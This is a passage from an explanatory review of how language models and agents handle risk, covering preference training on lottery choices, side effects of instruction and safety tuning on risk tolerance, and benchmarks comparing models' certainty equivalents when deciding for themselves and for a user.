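The benchmark's scoring is also risk-neutral. Lee and colleagues divide an agent's average true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, except in the robot-arm tasks, where they use the success rate. If we applied the return ratio to the delivery task, with money as the true reward, an agent that correctly took the safe route for the square-root user would score 5/5.5, or 0.91, while an agent that ignored the user's risk aversion would score 1.

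### Training language models on lottery choices

Researchers can test a language model without building an environment by describing a gamble in words and reading the model's answer. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) report the experiment closest to the procedure above. They generated random pairs of lotteries, had a synthetic user with a known utility function choose one from each pair, and trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

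The table shows how often two of the trained models matched the synthetic user's answers on new pairs. The ceiling is the accuracy of the true utility function, which is below 100% because the user's answers are noisy.

| Synthetic user | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 92.2% | 88.6% | 94.3% |
| Power utility, slightly risk-averse | 92.8% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
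| Power utility, risk-seeking | 98.3% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Exponential utility, α = 0.1 | 92.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Exponential utility, α = 2 | 90.9% | 87.2% | 98.6% |
| Prospect theory | 92.6% | 88.9% | 94.7% |

DPO mostly beat supervised training (learning to predict the user's answer) on the same choices. Putting up to 40 of the user's choices in the prompt, with no training, did not improve agreement. So preference training can teach a model a risk attitude when the questions are about lotteries, as the theory suggests.

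Accuracy is a less exact measure than a switching point because people with different risk attitudes agree on many questions. In the delivery example, if p is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the linear and square-root users disagree only when p is between 45% and 67%. An agent that had learned the linear user's attitude would still agree with the square-root user 78% of the time. Scoring each model against the users it did not train on would show how much of its accuracy depends on having learned the right risk attitude.

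The learned attitude also transferred unevenly. With four lotteries to choose from, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with the logarithmic user 77.8% of the time, against a ceiling of 86.2%. Wang and colleagues then gave a risk questionnaire to models trained on different power utilities. The models' answers differed most on financial risks and less on health, ethics, leisure and social life. An assistant trained on lottery questions may therefore not be equally careful with medical advice.

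### Side effects of ordinary alignment training

Most developers don't train models on lotteries, so it matters whether general alignment training changes a model's attitude to risk by accident. Wang and colleagues compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a 13-question scale of financial risk tolerance. The average score fell from 27.8 to 25.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 26.9 to 22.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. All four scores count as average tolerance. By comparison, prompting the tuned Llama model to be cautious lowered its score to 14.7.

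Tuning also made the models' lottery choices easier to predict with a utility function. The best-fitting function predicted 70% of the base Llama model's choices and 94% of the tuned model's. Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of preference training.

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) found a much larger change. They fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, either separately or together. They then asked each model 100 times how much of 10 dollars it would invest in an asset with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it.

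| Model | Average investment |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.98 dollars |
| Harmless | 5.00 dollars |
| Helpful | 4.98 dollars |
| All three combined | 1.82 dollars |

The fall from 6.98 to 1.82 is about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the original model's answers. Even when the models were prompted to be risk-loving, the combined model invested the least.

But these amounts are a poor measure of risk attitude. On average, the asset returns what the investor puts in, so a risk-neutral investor doesn't mind how much they invest. A risk-averse investor should invest nothing, so no degree of risk aversion explains an investment of 1.82 dollars. The harmless model answered 5 dollars every time, which could easily be a tendency to name the middle of the range.

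A second task is more informative because its two assets had different average returns. The models divided money between a stock index and US Treasury notes. With return figures from outside recessions, the original model put 54% into stocks and the combined model put in 35%. With figures from recessions, they put in 43% and 4%, respectively.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model in an unusual way. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of learning from comparisons, and their combined dataset had about 180 examples, a quarter of which they kept for validation. They describe the original model as mostly risk-neutral in the introduction but mostly risk-loving in the results. The experiment shows that a small amount of safety-related training can change a model's answers about investments, but it doesn't show that RLHF makes current models risk-averse.

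Training a model to be cautious can have side effects. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training on a written constitution raised a model's score on a test of risk aversion from 0.53 to 0.95, but it also raised the model's score on a test of short-sightedness from 0.33 to 0.70. Some baseline models reached the length limit before naming an option, so their scores are unreliable.

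### Current models and the people they act for

Studies of finished models have reached different conclusions about their default attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their average return and standard deviation, and all twelve were risk-averse. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found that the two models it tested, Llama and OLMo, were strongly inclined to take risks.

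Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. Buchanan and Foster required single-token answers, which left no room for reasoning. In their tests, moving an option to another position or adding a clearly worse third option could also change the strength of a model's preference. These changes can reverse a choice when the model is nearly indifferent, which is where a tester looks for the switching point.

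Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured certainty equivalents directly. In one task, models chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a guaranteed amount from 5 to 15 tokens, with 50 repetitions of each choice. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure counts as risk-neutral because a model that prefers the gamble to a guaranteed 9 tokens, but takes a guaranteed 10 over the gamble, has a switching point of about 9.5. The user with square-root utility would value the gamble at 5 tokens, the lowest guaranteed amount offered.

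Successive models differ in many ways, so this trend can't isolate the effect of preference training. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the expected value. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the amounts together or explained their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. If that suspicion is right, a model's answers to lottery questions may show how it does arithmetic rather than how it would act when nobody states the odds.

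In the task most relevant to risk alignment, models had to use their estimate of a person's preferences to decide for that person. The table gives certainty equivalents for gambles worth 10 tokens on average.

| Model | Deciding for itself | Deciding for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
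| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Like GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B showed no reliable difference. The models that became more cautious had no information about the individual user, so they were applying a general assumption about people. That assumption would make Kimi K3 too cautious for the linear user and not cautious enough for the square-root user. A test of risk alignment would show the model some of one user's choices and then check whether its certainty equivalent moved towards that user's.

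The result of such a test also depends on the amounts at stake. In another task, the gamble paid 50% more or 50% less than its average with equal chance, and the average ranged from 10 dollars to 10 million. At any scale, the square-root user would give up 6.7% of the average to avoid this risk, and a user with logarithmic utility would give up 13.4%. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at 10 dollars but about 15% at 10 million, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%. Opus 5 would therefore seem to roughly match the square-root user at small stakes, but at the largest it was more cautious than the logarithmic user.

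These gambles all had even odds, so they could not show whether a model exaggerates small probabilities. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent. A tester could check this by giving the same model a task such as booking deliveries, where it must work out from past records how often each route fails, and comparing its bookings with its answers about lotteries with the same odds.
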